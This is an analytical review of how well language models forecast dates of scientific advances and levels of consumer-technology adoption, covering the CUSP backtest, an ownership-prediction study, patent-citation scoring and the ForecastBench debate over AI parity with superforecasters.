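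In a live test, the outcome can't leak because it hasn't happened yet, but human forecasts of it can. For example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and a model that has read their odds can match the crowd by copying them. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose showing the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

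A live test also covers only one stretch of history, and its outcomes are not independent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions asked in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on who won the presidential election. A forecaster who assumed one winner and answered accordingly had a good chance of beating an honest one who allowed for both. Similarly, a single subsidy law could move the dates for electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels together, so fifty questions about them might provide only a few independent pieces of evidence. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, which is quick in a backtest but takes years in a live test.

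Waiting for outcomes is the main problem in testing adoption forecasts. If a live test starts in December 2026, a year later it can score only the probabilities for 2027, and the forecasts for 2035 will still be censored. By 2035, people will have stopped using those models, and the results will apply to newer models only if the bias has persisted through several generations of training. Developers who use these scores as rewards to train a model to predict dates better face the same delay.

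## Dating scientific advances: the CUSP experiment

One way to avoid the wait is to use advances that have already happened but that a model may not have read about. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting Scientific Progress with Artificial Intelligence*, using 4,760 research results from January 2024 to March 2026. Their test, CUSP (Cutoff-conditioned Unseen Scientific Progress), includes 2,755 questions about the month in which a result will arrive. All six models gave dates that were too late on average, by between five months and three years. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have "a strong bias toward delayed outcomes", which would be a stasis bias. But the sample includes only events that had happened by March 2026, which can make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look late.

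The dates in CUSP are publication dates, which are closer to invention than to adoption. A model could therefore predict dates that are too late for laboratory results and still too early for sales.

### From an abstract to a date

About four-fifths of the date questions come from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The others concern AI and come from papers that were popular online and from 59 records on AI leaderboards. Biology and AI each make up about a quarter of all the events, and nearly all the rest are in medicine, neuroscience, materials science, physics, environmental science and chemistry.

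GPT-4o wrote the questions from each paper's abstract, leaving out any name the paper had coined, since a new name could give the answer away. One paper from October 2025 described thin films that block electromagnetic interference. The yes-or-no question is whether, by October 2025, a method will achieve about 70 decibels of shielding at a thickness of one micrometre and about 80 at 1.9 micrometres, and work with USB 3.0 flash drives and flexible Schottky diodes. An altered version raises the figures to 75 and 85 decibels, and its correct answer is no. In other questions, the model picks the successful method from four candidates, proposes a method, or, for the date question, gives a month. Another model, Grok-3, checked the questions against the abstracts and rejected those that were vague or inaccurate, which removed 42% of the date questions.

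A model can predict an advance but get its date wrong. DeepSeek R1, whose training data ended in July 2024, answered questions about GLM-4.5, a language model released in August 2025. It correctly predicted that a model of limited size would reach certain test scores by then, and it picked the right design from the four options. But it predicted the result for July 2026, 11 months late.

The date score for each answer is e^(−0.1d), where d is the number of months between the forecast date and the true date. A forecast of the right month scores 1, DeepSeek R1's 11-month error scores 0.33, and a four-year error would score 0.01. Because the score ignores direction, the table also gives the signed error, which is positive when the forecast date is after the true date.

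| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Average forecast | Mean error (months) | Median error (months) | Within 3 months | Within 6 | Within 12 | Within 24 | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | Dec 2023 | Jul 2025 | +4.9 | +4.0 | 25% | 46% | 75% | 94% | 0.500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2025 | Jun 2026 | +15.7 | +17.0 | 11% | 18% | 31% | 56% | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2026 | +17.4 | +14.0 | 12% | 21% | 33% | 49% | 0.241 |
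| DeepSeek R1 | Jul 2024 | Aug 2026 | +17.9 | +13.0 | 13% | 26% | 48% | 79% | 0.288 |
| GPT-OSS | Jun 2024 | Jun 2027 | +27.5 | +15.0 | 15% | 26% | 43% | 62% | 0.300 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Feb 2028 | +35.9 | +26.0 | 7% | 13% | 26% | 47% | 0.178 |
| "July 2025" every time | – | Jul 2025 | +5 | +5 | 26% | 48% | 78% | 100% | 0.52 |

The last row is not a model but the calculated score for giving the same month for every question, if the true dates were spread evenly over the 27 months. LLaMA 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta and by far the best of the six, did slightly worse than this on nearly every measure. Wu and colleagues found that its answers bunch around the middle of 2025, so its good score probably comes more from this habit happening to suit the test period than from any ability to tell which results were close. Answering "February 2025", the average true date, for every question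 would have scored 0.55. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody in 2023 could have known which months the test would cover. Still, a forecaster with real information about individual results should beat a fixed date, and none of the six models did.

Many of the questions put to models with later cutoffs concerned events from before the cutoff, so they were not forecasts. This was true of about 71% of GPT-5.4's yes-or-no questions. All four models with events on both sides of their cutoff scored better at dating the later ones, the opposite of what one might expect. GPT-OSS scored 0.126 on events before its cutoff and 0.336 on those after it. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to models giving certain dates repeatedly, which happen to be closer to recent events. The wording of the questions may also contribute. Their sample date question asks "by which date in the future" an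 AI system will reach a certain score on a difficult exam. A model that takes this literally has to name a month after its cutoff, so its answer will be too late for any event before the cutoff.

On a random sample of 500 questions, GPT-5.4's dates were off by 39 months on average, counting early and late misses alike. That is more than twice its mean signed error, so some of its dates must have been far too early. GPT-4o's dates were off by an average of 34 months on the same questions, about the same as its mean signed error, so nearly all of its large misses were late. A stasis bias therefore describes GPT-4o's answers much better than GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 may sometimes have confused a new result with an older one in its training data.

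### Yes or no by a given month

The yes-or-no questions test feasibility, meaning whether a result will arrive by a stated month. Of the 6,411 questions, 2,755 describe a real result and 3,656 describe an altered one.

| Model | Right on real results | Right on altered results | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 77% | 51.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 18% | 78% | 51.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 70% | 51.3% |
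| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 40% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 49% | 48.1% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 93% | 9% | 45.3% |
| "No" every time | 0% | 100% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues describe these results as near chance, and the results look worse when compared with the last row. More than half of the correct answers are no, so always answering no would have beaten every model. This also explains why the three models that answered no most often rank highest.

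The models' answers barely differed between real and altered results. LLaMA 3.3 answered yes to 93% of the questions about real results and 91% of those about altered ones. Four of the six models answered yes slightly more often for the altered results, although raising a threshold can only make a result less likely. This is not strictly a contradiction, because the two sets don't match question for question.

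There is reason to judge the models leniently here. Paleka and colleagues warn that questions written after the event tend to be too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. Their example, from another dataset, is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The shielding question, with its flash drives and Schottky diodes, is also too specific. A sensible person asked about it in 2024 would probably have said no, because few combinations that precise come true by a set month. GPT-4o and GPT-OSS may have answered no for the same reason.

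The "no" labels are also less certain than they seem. In one altered question, GPT-4o added a condition about particles smaller than two nanometres to a finding about metal catalysts. GPT-5.4, allowed to search the web, found the paper and answered yes. Wu and colleagues count this as a mistake because the abstract doesn't mention that size, but the omission doesn't prove that nobody had shown it. With unrestricted search, GPT-5.4 had a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.02 on real results and about 0.5 on altered ones, twice the score from answering 50% every time. If it scored that badly with access to the published papers, either it misread them or some of the labels are wrong, and in both cases the questions measure something besides foresight.

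The models were much better at recognising how a result would be achieved. GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four candidates 82% of the time and LLaMA 3.3 did so 43% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Older news and stated confidence

Wu and colleagues also tested whether web search would help. They gave it to four of the models on 500 questions, once without limits and once restricted to information from before the model's cutoff. For events after each model's cutoff, date scores with the restricted search rose from 0.24 to 0.31 for GPT-5.4, from 0.18 to 0.38 for GPT-4o, and only from 0.27 to 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's average miss also fell from 34 months to 21, though some of its improvement may be due to leakage, since date limits on search are unreliable.

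With unrestricted search, GPT-5.4 scored 0.75 on the same later events. Wu and colleagues call the difference between scores with the two kinds of search a "forecasting gap" and treat it as a measure of what models fail to foresee. This seems too harsh, because unrestricted search lets a model look up the publication date, and even a perfect forecaster without that access would do worse than someone who had it. Wu and colleagues also say the gap widens for highly cited papers, from 0.06 to 0.875 points on GPT-5.4's ten-point score for proposing methods, but the 0.875 figure is based on two papers. DeepSeek R1 had 51 papers in the most cited group, and its gap was smaller for that group than for the least cited one.

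On yes-or-no questions, the models' average stated confidence ranged from 56% to 76%, but they were right about half the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well calibrated when choosing between methods, so they can estimate their own reliability on some tasks.

Whether the models were overconfident about dates depends on how close a forecast must be to count as correct. When forecasts had to fall within 12 months of the true date, five of the six models were overconfident. GPT-4o was the worst, with 77% confidence and 26% of its dates close enough. LLaMA 3.3 was almost exactly calibrated. With a 24-month limit, only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were overconfident, and DeepSeek R1 was underconfident, with 68% confidence and 79% of its dates close enough. Probabilities over a range of dates, instead of a single confidence figure for one month, could have settled the question.

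### Why a perfect forecaster would look late

Suppose someone lists 1,000 results that scientists might achieve, and the waiting time for each follows an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. A result that hasn't arrived yet is then as likely to arrive next month as it was in the first month. A forecaster who knows the distribution gives each result a median date of 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5, years from now. These forecasts are calibrated because half of the results should arrive before that date.

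Two years later, a tester collects the results that have arrived. Their share is

1 − e^(−2/5) = 0.33

and their average waiting time is

5 − 2e^(−2/5) / (1 − e^(−2/5)) = 0.93 years.

The tester compares 0.93 years with the forecast of 3.5 and concludes that the forecaster is about two and a half years too late. Every forecast in the sample looks late because no result in it took more than two years. The tester never sees the other 670 or so results, including the 500 that will take longer than the forecast.

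How large this effect is depends on how long the waits usually are:

| Mean wait for all results | Median forecast | Share arriving within 2 years | Average wait of those | Apparent error of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7 years | 86% | 0.69 years | none |
| 2 years | 1.4 years | 63% | 0.84 years | +7 months |
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 33% | 0.93 years | +30 months |
| 10 years | 6.9 years | 18% | 0.97 years | +72 months |

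A perfect forecaster would have a mean error of 35.9 months, the same as GPT-4o's, if the waits averaged between five and six years. The average wait for CUSP is unknown, so nobody can calculate a correction to subtract from GPT-4o's error. Calculating it would require a list of the results that someone could have asked about in 2023 and that still haven't arrived, which nobody has.

The sample also includes no events after March 2026, so a forecast of a later date, such as 2029, has no chance of being proved right. Five of the six models have an average forecast later than that month.

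*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) describes the general problem. In a simulation with 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly, the forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed. The bias also appears in real data from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of 2,018 events with known outcomes, only 35 had a deadline still in the future, and these were included because they had happened early. Including them raised the observed frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points.

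Lehmann's simplest remedy is to drop any forecast whose deadline hasn't passed. That works for Metaculus, where people wrote the questions in advance, but it wouldn't fix CUSP. CUSP's date questions have no deadline. The deadlines in its yes-or-no questions have all passed, but GPT-4o set them to the month in which the result appeared, and events that didn't happen could not become questions. Lehmann prefers to collect probabilities for each period, so that a tester can score the periods that have passed. A fair version of CUSP would need these probabilities and a list of candidate results drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed.

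Wu and colleagues compare events before and after each model's cutoff, and they vary what the models can look up. These checks address leakage and knowledge but not truncation, because every event compared had happened by March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the later events are an especially narrow selection, since each had to happen within seven months of the model's cutoff.

Truncation may also explain part of the difference between fields. The average date score was 0.46 for AI, 0.29 for medicine and 0.19 for chemistry, and Wu and colleagues infer that progress in AI is easier to time. In two subfields closer to commercial technology, the average was 0.27 for perovskite solar cells and 0.13 for energy storage, though from only 50 and 25 events. But the events in each field come from the same 27 months, so a field scores well when models expect its results soon. If the wait is about a year for an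 AI result and five or ten years for a new battery material, even a perfect forecaster's dates would look about right in AI and years too late in materials science, as the table above shows.

### Differences that truncation cannot explain

Truncation affects all models that answer the same questions, so it can't explain why they disagree. The cleanest comparison is between GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, whose cutoffs are two months apart. Every event came after both cutoffs, yet the models' average forecasts differ by 31 months. They can't both be calibrated, whatever the true waiting times are, but the experiment doesn't show which is closer.

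The models' yes-or-no answers are consistent with their dates. LLaMA 3.3 answered yes to nearly everything and gave the earliest dates, while GPT-4o and GPT-OSS answered no about four times in five and gave the latest. Each model seems to lean towards sooner or later, largely regardless of the result in question. Only the altered questions in the backtest can reveal hype bias, because they alone concern things that, if the labels are right, did not happen. LLaMA 3.3 answered yes to 91% of them, the highest share of the six models, even though its dates show a mild stasis bias.

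There is only weak evidence that all language models share a stasis bias, but much stronger evidence that their dates are poor. Newer models may differ, since GPT-5.4, the most recent of the six, was released in March 2026 and has since been replaced. The results give little basis for predicting the direction of newer models' errors, because the two models with the oldest training data ranked first and last on dates.

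Wu and colleagues also wrote a set of questions about the real future, which they call the Time Capsule. Examples include the highest superconducting temperature reported by December 2027 and the first mainly AI-designed drug to be approved in the United States. The drug question is the closest CUSP comes to covering a market launch. These questions avoid truncation as long as testers eventually score all of them, including those about events that did not happen. So far Wu and colleagues have used them only to compare the models with one another, but this has already revealed one kind of error. DeepSeek R1 forecast that the best score reached by any AI system on a difficult exam would be 64% by April 2027 and 62% by October 2027, although the best score to date cannot decrease.

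## Predicting ownership of 65 consumer technologies

CUSP's dates are for research results, which can be years away from a first sale. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, by Irina Vartanova and colleagues, measures the level of use directly. It tests whether a product's qualities predict how many people own it. Language models rated each product on qualities such as usefulness and ease of use, and a statistical formula predicted ownership levels from the ratings. No model gave a date or a probability, so the study can't show whether a model is calibrated.

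### The surveys and the ratings

In March and April 2022, Vartanova and colleagues surveyed 678 US adults through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Respondents ticked which products they had heard of and which they or someone in their household owned. The 65 products had reached the US market between 2002 and 2018. Ownership ranged from 69% for smart TVs to zero for window-cleaning robots, with a median of 8.4%. The list includes flops, such as self-tying shoes, that collections of completed adoption curves leave out. In January 2025, the team asked 683 people the same ownership questions.

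Each 2022 respondent also rated about four products, on a scale from 1 to 7, using statements from UTAUT2, a standard questionnaire about why individuals take up a technology. Hardly anyone owned some of the products, so respondents were asked what people in general think of them rather than about their own experience. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rated all 65 products on the same statements, without web access.

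The table explains the six attributes and gives the correlation between each set of ratings and ownership in 2022, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Attribute | What the statements say | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | It is useful and helps people get things done faster | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Hedonic motivation | It is fun to use | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
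| Effort expectancy | It is easy to learn and use | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Social influence | People use it if others recommend it or think they should | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Facilitating conditions | People know how to use it, can get help, and own things that work with it | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Price value | It is reasonably priced and good value | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The main formula uses only the first four attributes, although the last two have some of the highest correlations. Price value overlaps with the other ratings, and a product may not have a price before its launch. Help and compatible accessories become easier to find as more people own a product, so a high rating for facilitating conditions is partly a result of adoption.

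### From ratings to ownership

If s is the share of people who own a product, the formula is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b₁(usefulness) + b₂(fun) + b₃(ease) + b₄(social influence) + c·ln(age + 1)

Age is the number of years since products of that kind went on sale. A penalised regression fits a, b and c to the survey, pulling b and c towards zero to avoid fitting noise in the sample. It also keeps b and c from being negative because, under the theory behind the questionnaire, each quality should help adoption. Ease of use received the largest weight for both models. With Opus's ratings, a product one standard deviation easier to use than another has about twice the odds of ownership, other things being equal. Vartanova and colleagues warn against reading much into any single weight, since several attributes are correlated.

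The researchers tested the formula on one product at a time. To predict ownership of air fryers, for example, they fitted it to the other 64 products and then entered the age and ratings of air fryers. The table shows the average size of the error over all products and both surveys. The "9%" row follows from the study's published ownership figures but does not appear in the study.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean error (percentage points) |
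|---|---|
| Average ownership of the other products | 15.1 |
| Age alone | 14.4 |
| "9%" for every product | 13.2 |
| Age and human ratings | 12.0 |
| Age and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Age and Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

Vartanova and colleagues compare the ratings with age alone, which makes the human ratings look more useful than they are. A few very popular products pull the average up, so answering 9% for every product would have given an error within about a point of the formula with human ratings. With the models' ratings, the error is about six points lower than with that constant answer. The models' ratings also contain information about individual products. When the team randomly gave each product another product's Opus ratings, and repeated this 100 times, the error averaged 14.8 points and never fell as low as 7.1.

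An average error of seven points is still large when half of the products have ownership of 8.4% or less. The errors were larger for familiar products, which more people own. For the 26 products that at least 60% of respondents recognised, the formula's average error was 9.9 points with Opus's ratings and 13.3 with human ratings. At least 40 people rated each of these products, so a shortage of human raters doesn't explain the models' advantage.

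Part of the explanation may be that the models interpreted social influence differently from the human raters. Their ratings of it had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.03 for Opus and 0.11 for GPT-5.5) but a much stronger one with ownership. Vartanova and colleagues think the models took the statements to be about how widely people use a product. If so, the formula predicts ownership partly from the model's own estimate of ownership. That would help estimate how many people own air fryers today, but not how many will own a product that nobody owns yet.

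### Did the models already know which products had succeeded?

Neither model could have reproduced the survey results from its training data, because they were unpublished. But by 2026 both models' training data covered the success of air fryers and the failure of self-tying shoes, which could have influenced ratings of each product's usefulness or ease of use.

To check for this, Vartanova and colleagues compared an earlier and a later release from each developer (Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.8, and GPT-5 with GPT-5.5). They chose sixteen products from 2024 and early 2025 whose reception could be covered in the later release's training data but not in the earlier one's. If knowledge of outcomes affects the ratings, the later release's ratings for usefulness, enjoyment and value for money should be higher for successful products and lower for failures than the earlier release's.

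They found no such pattern. For the few products where a change in the model's knowledge could be dated, the ratings of successes and failures moved in the same direction. Opus's ratings moved least for the products where its knowledge had changed most (a correlation of −0.65), and GPT's ratings showed no relationship to changes in its knowledge.

However, ratings also shift between releases for reasons other than hindsight. On the 65 older products, whose outcomes were already known when both releases were trained, ratings moved by an average of 0.26 points for Opus and 0.15 for GPT, about eleven and four times what random variation between answers would produce. With only a few clear outcomes, a modest effect of hindsight could easily go unnoticed.

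The check also can't rule out recall for the 65 products behind the main result. The newest of them went on sale in 2018, long before the training data of either early release ended. A before-and-after comparison would need a release whose training data covered what an air fryer does but not how popular it became, and neither developer's earlier release qualifies. Vartanova and colleagues therefore call the check suggestive rather than decisive. Asking the models directly what share of households own each product would also help. If their answers were as accurate as the formula's predictions, recall would be the simpler explanation for the formula's success.

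### Level is easier to predict than change

In the analysis that matters most for timing, Vartanova and colleagues predicted the change in a product's ownership between 2022 and 2025 from its 2022 ownership and its age, first without the ratings and then with them.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean error in the change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No change | 3.23 |
| The average change of the other products | 3.02 |
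| 2022 ownership and age | 2.56 |
| The same, with human ratings | 2.55 |
| The same, with Opus 4.7's ratings | 2.59 |
| The same, with GPT-5.5's ratings | 2.61 |

The errors are smaller than before only because the changes were small. Compared with age alone, Opus's ratings halved the error in predicting the level of ownership, but no set of ratings improved the prediction of change. Even the advantage over predicting no change is uncertain. With Opus's ratings it is 0.64 points, and the 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

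This is weak evidence that the ratings are unrelated to growth, because there was little growth to predict. Ownership of 34 of the 65 products moved by less than two points. Only six moved by ten or more: air fryers, video doorbells, cordless vacuum cleaners, wireless earbuds, steel straws and mattresses in a box. The result therefore depends heavily on a handful of products. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve, even a perfect forecaster would predict little change over three years near either end of it.

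Sampling error adds to the problem. The respondents were divided between two lists of products, so roughly 340 people answered about each product in each year. If true ownership had stayed at 25%, two independent samples of that size would still differ by two to three points on average. Over all 65 products, chance alone would produce an average change of nearly two points, so much of the measured 3.2-point change was noise that no forecaster could have predicted. Sampling error may also explain some of the 17 apparent declines, although the drop in smart speakers from 39% to 34% could be real.

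A forecast of no change would have had a slight stasis bias, because ownership rose for 48 of the 65 products and the average rose from 15.9% to 18.3%.

The formula for ownership levels can't reliably predict adoption dates either. It includes product age, but for all three sets of ratings, the confidence interval for the effect of age extends down to zero. The data therefore don't establish that ownership grows as a product gets older, let alone how fast, so raising the age until predicted ownership reaches 50% wouldn't give a reliable date. To predict when a product will reach an adoption milestone, a forecaster would still need a diffusion curve, such as the Bass model, and a way to estimate its speed.

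### Eleven predictions for 2027

Vartanova and colleagues also predicted 2027 ownership for eleven products from 2025 and 2026. They published the predictions in advance, so researchers can score them against a later survey.

| Product | With Opus 4.7's ratings | With GPT-5.5's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic chef's knife | 5.61% | 7.90% |
| Countertop cooking robot | 4.22% | 4.01% |
| Lollipop that plays music through the bones of the head | 2.77% | 4.43% |
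| Microbe-based kitchen composter | 2.16% | 3.00% |
| Pocket food-allergen detector | 1.80% | 3.77% |
| Earbud that records brain activity | 1.11% | 2.29% |
| 1X Neo, a humanoid home robot | 1.04% | 0.44% |
| Home compactor for soft plastic | 0.88% | 2.70% |
| Always-listening AI wristband | 0.58% | 1.38% |
| Device that blocks nearby microphones | 0.47% | 0.40% |
| Unitree R1, a humanoid robot for developers | 0.36% | 0.17% |

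The predictions for the Neo already look too high. The United States has about 130 million households, so 1.04% would be about 1.35 million robots and 0.44% about 570,000. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), an announcement by the manufacturer, gives a capacity of 10,000 robots a year and a target of more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. Even if 1X met its production goals by making 10,000 robots in 2026 and 100,000 in 2027, and sold every one to a different American household, ownership at the end of 2027 would be less than 0.1%, about a fifth of the lower prediction and a twelfth of the higher one.

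This would be a hype bias, but it may come from the formula rather than the models. The main formula leaves out price and factory capacity, and the youngest product in its data was already four years old in 2022, so a prediction for a robot one or two years after launch goes well beyond the data. The predictions are also for the kind of people who answer surveys on Prolific, who may own more gadgets than the average household.

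Small errors in 2027 would be weak evidence that the ratings predict ownership. If nobody in the survey owned any of the eleven products, the average error would be 1.9 points with Opus's ratings and 2.8 with GPT-5.5's, far below the 7.1 and 7.5 in the main test. A scorer should therefore compare the predictions with a flat forecast of zero and check whether they put the products in the right order. The survey would also need more than 340 respondents, because in a sample that size 1.04% is three or four owners and 0.44% is one or two, too few to tell which model's ratings came closer. Even a good result would show only that the ratings predict the level of ownership soon after launch. Testing whether they predict growth would take repeated surveys of the same products over many years.

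*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested 19 models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay towards products before they exist. The models received short summaries without the product's name or the amount raised so far, and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. The researchers published the resulting rankings before the fundraising closed, so the models could not have seen the outcomes. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best of three investors with MBA training and 56% for the pooled answers of 346 managers.

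So a model's judgement of a new product's appeal doesn't have to depend on hindsight. But 30 projects are too few to separate the better forecasters reliably, and the gap between Gemini and the best investor is not quite statistically significant. Money pledged over a few weeks measures demand before launch, not how many people will use the product. Because the models only ranked the projects, the test doesn't measure their calibration or how well they predict dates.

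### Which biotechnology papers do patents cite?

*Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (Tao, Thelwall and colleagues, 2026) also tested predictions of "how much" rather than "when", but at a stage much closer to invention. It tested whether models could judge from a biotechnology paper how often later patents would cite it. A patent citation suggests that an inventor drew on the research, though patent examiners add some citations too, and most patents never become successful products.

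Tao and colleagues used 107,615 papers from 1980 to 2015. Because most papers receive no patent citations, they collected every cited paper that matched their search but only a random sample of 20,000 uncited ones. They counted each uncited paper about 23 times in the correlations to restore the true proportions. GPT-5-mini, Qwen-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 read each paper's title, abstract and details such as its authors and funding, then scored its likely technological impact ten years after publication on a scale from 0 to 100. The models also scored five features that might make research useful to inventors, such as whether it solves a specific technical problem. The impact scores agreed better with the citation counts than the feature scores did, and GPT-5-mini performed best overall.

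The rank correlation between GPT-5-mini's scores and patent citations varied widely by field. It was 0.49 for papers in pharmacology, 0.11 in the social sciences and 0.06 in business and management. When Tao and colleagues compared each field's average score with its average citations, the correlation was much higher, at 0.90. The scores could therefore predict that immunology produces more patentable research than economics, but were much less reliable for predicting which immunology papers would be cited in patents.

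The scores were most useful for drawing up a shortlist. Papers with high scores were 10.6 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to fall in the highest of three bands of actual impact. But the scores missed 44% of the papers in that band, and the ranking became less reliable among the highest-scoring papers. Some sources with almost no patent citations, such as the *Chinese Bulletin of Life Sciences*, averaged more than 40 points. Tao and colleagues suggest that technical vocabulary and talk of applications may raise a score whether or not anyone uses the research, a form of hype bias, but that a high score without citations could also reflect unexploited potential.

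The study could have tested timing, because the models also gave scores for two and five years after publication. But the main comparisons use the ten-year scores and each paper's total citations up to January 2026. A paper from 1980 had 46 years to accumulate citations and one from 2015 had about ten, so the results don't show whether a model can distinguish fast uptake from slow.

Hindsight is a more serious problem here than in the ownership study. All the papers were more than ten years old when the models scored them, and the training data probably include descriptions of the most famous ones and the products that followed. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the results. They say that only a test on new papers, or on models without later information, could show forecasting ability.

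*SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) provides models that could allow such a test. Gebhart and Funk trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, using only papers, patents and web pages from that year or earlier. Each model turns a document into a list of numbers instead of answering questions, and a simple regression can use those numbers to predict, for example, how many US patents will cite a paper. The 2013 and 2025 models both averaged 30.9 out of 100 on four prediction tasks, including this one, so twelve more years of text did not change the average score. But hindsight could still enter through the regression, because Gebhart and Funk fitted it to outcomes from the same years as the test documents. A fair test would fit the 2013 model's regression to citations made by 2013, then use it to predict citations of papers published afterwards.

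## Live tournaments and benchmarks that ask for dates

Live tests avoid the hindsight problem that affects the ownership and patent studies. Several organisations run such tests continuously, and in 2026 the best AI systems roughly matched expert human forecasters. But almost all of the scored questions are yes-or-no questions about the next few weeks or months, and only a few benchmarks require a date.

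### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain the design in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public statistics on subjects such as share prices, the economy and riots. One from September 2025 asks whether a measure of long-term inflation expectations will be higher a year later. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. For each market question, systems on the main leaderboard receive the market's probability from about ten days before the deadline for submitting forecasts, and they may also use search engines and other tools.

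Different systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price, so a forecaster who does as well as the market gets zero and one who does better gets a negative score. On dataset questions, it uses a statistical model to estimate difficulty from how all the forecasters did. The two question types count equally in the overall score.

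The human standard comes from 39 superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. As of October 2025, they still led with an adjusted score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better).

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were likely as accurate as superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, that chance was between 14% and 16%. Cassi's system was also the first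 AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

Not finding a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the institute says only "likely". It warns that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time. It also says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with quantile questions, which ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. For example, a forecaster might have to give a number of electric cars that sales have a 90% chance of exceeding. Such questions would bring the benchmark much closer to adoption forecasting. Neither the round nor the questions seem to have appeared by early December. In late November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

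### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its article *Not So Fast* points out that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts have not changed since July 2024. The superforecasters also hardly updated their answers and worked largely alone, although randomised trials have found that teams do better. An earlier Good Judgment article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quoted a superforecaster who feared that with so many AI entries, one would eventually beat the human score by chance.

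A second complaint was that the systems might just be copying the market prices in their prompts. Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and that it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the index score a forecaster would get by copying the market's forecasts. The published index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the adjusted Brier score plus the market's average Brier score over all questions. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasting scores 100.

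| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 50 |
| The institute's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| A copy of the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the market price in the prompt. In a stricter test of 527 entries, Dominus found 442 significantly worse than the market and none significantly better, after correcting for multiple tests. *The Copier Line* describes this as losing to the price "they were shown", which is a little unfair to the entrants because the test uses the price on the day forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer and more accurate than the one in the prompt, so some of the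 442 may have matched the price they were shown.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and both did beat it when tested individually (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute had named Cassi's system because it topped the same leaderboard, on many of the same questions, so its p-value overstates the certainty of its lead over the market.

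This is consistent with the parity finding, since the system and the superforecasters could be equally good even if neither improves much on the market. Cassi's index is nearly six points higher than a copy of the supplied price would score, so copying alone can't explain its rank.

In the table, the institute's basic models did hardly better without the market price than someone answering 50% every time. Those models had no access to news, and the strongest systems would do better. The result without market prices matters more for technology adoption, because few adoption milestones have a market, let alone an active one. For example, a model asked when half of German homes will have a heat pump has no crowd estimate to start from.

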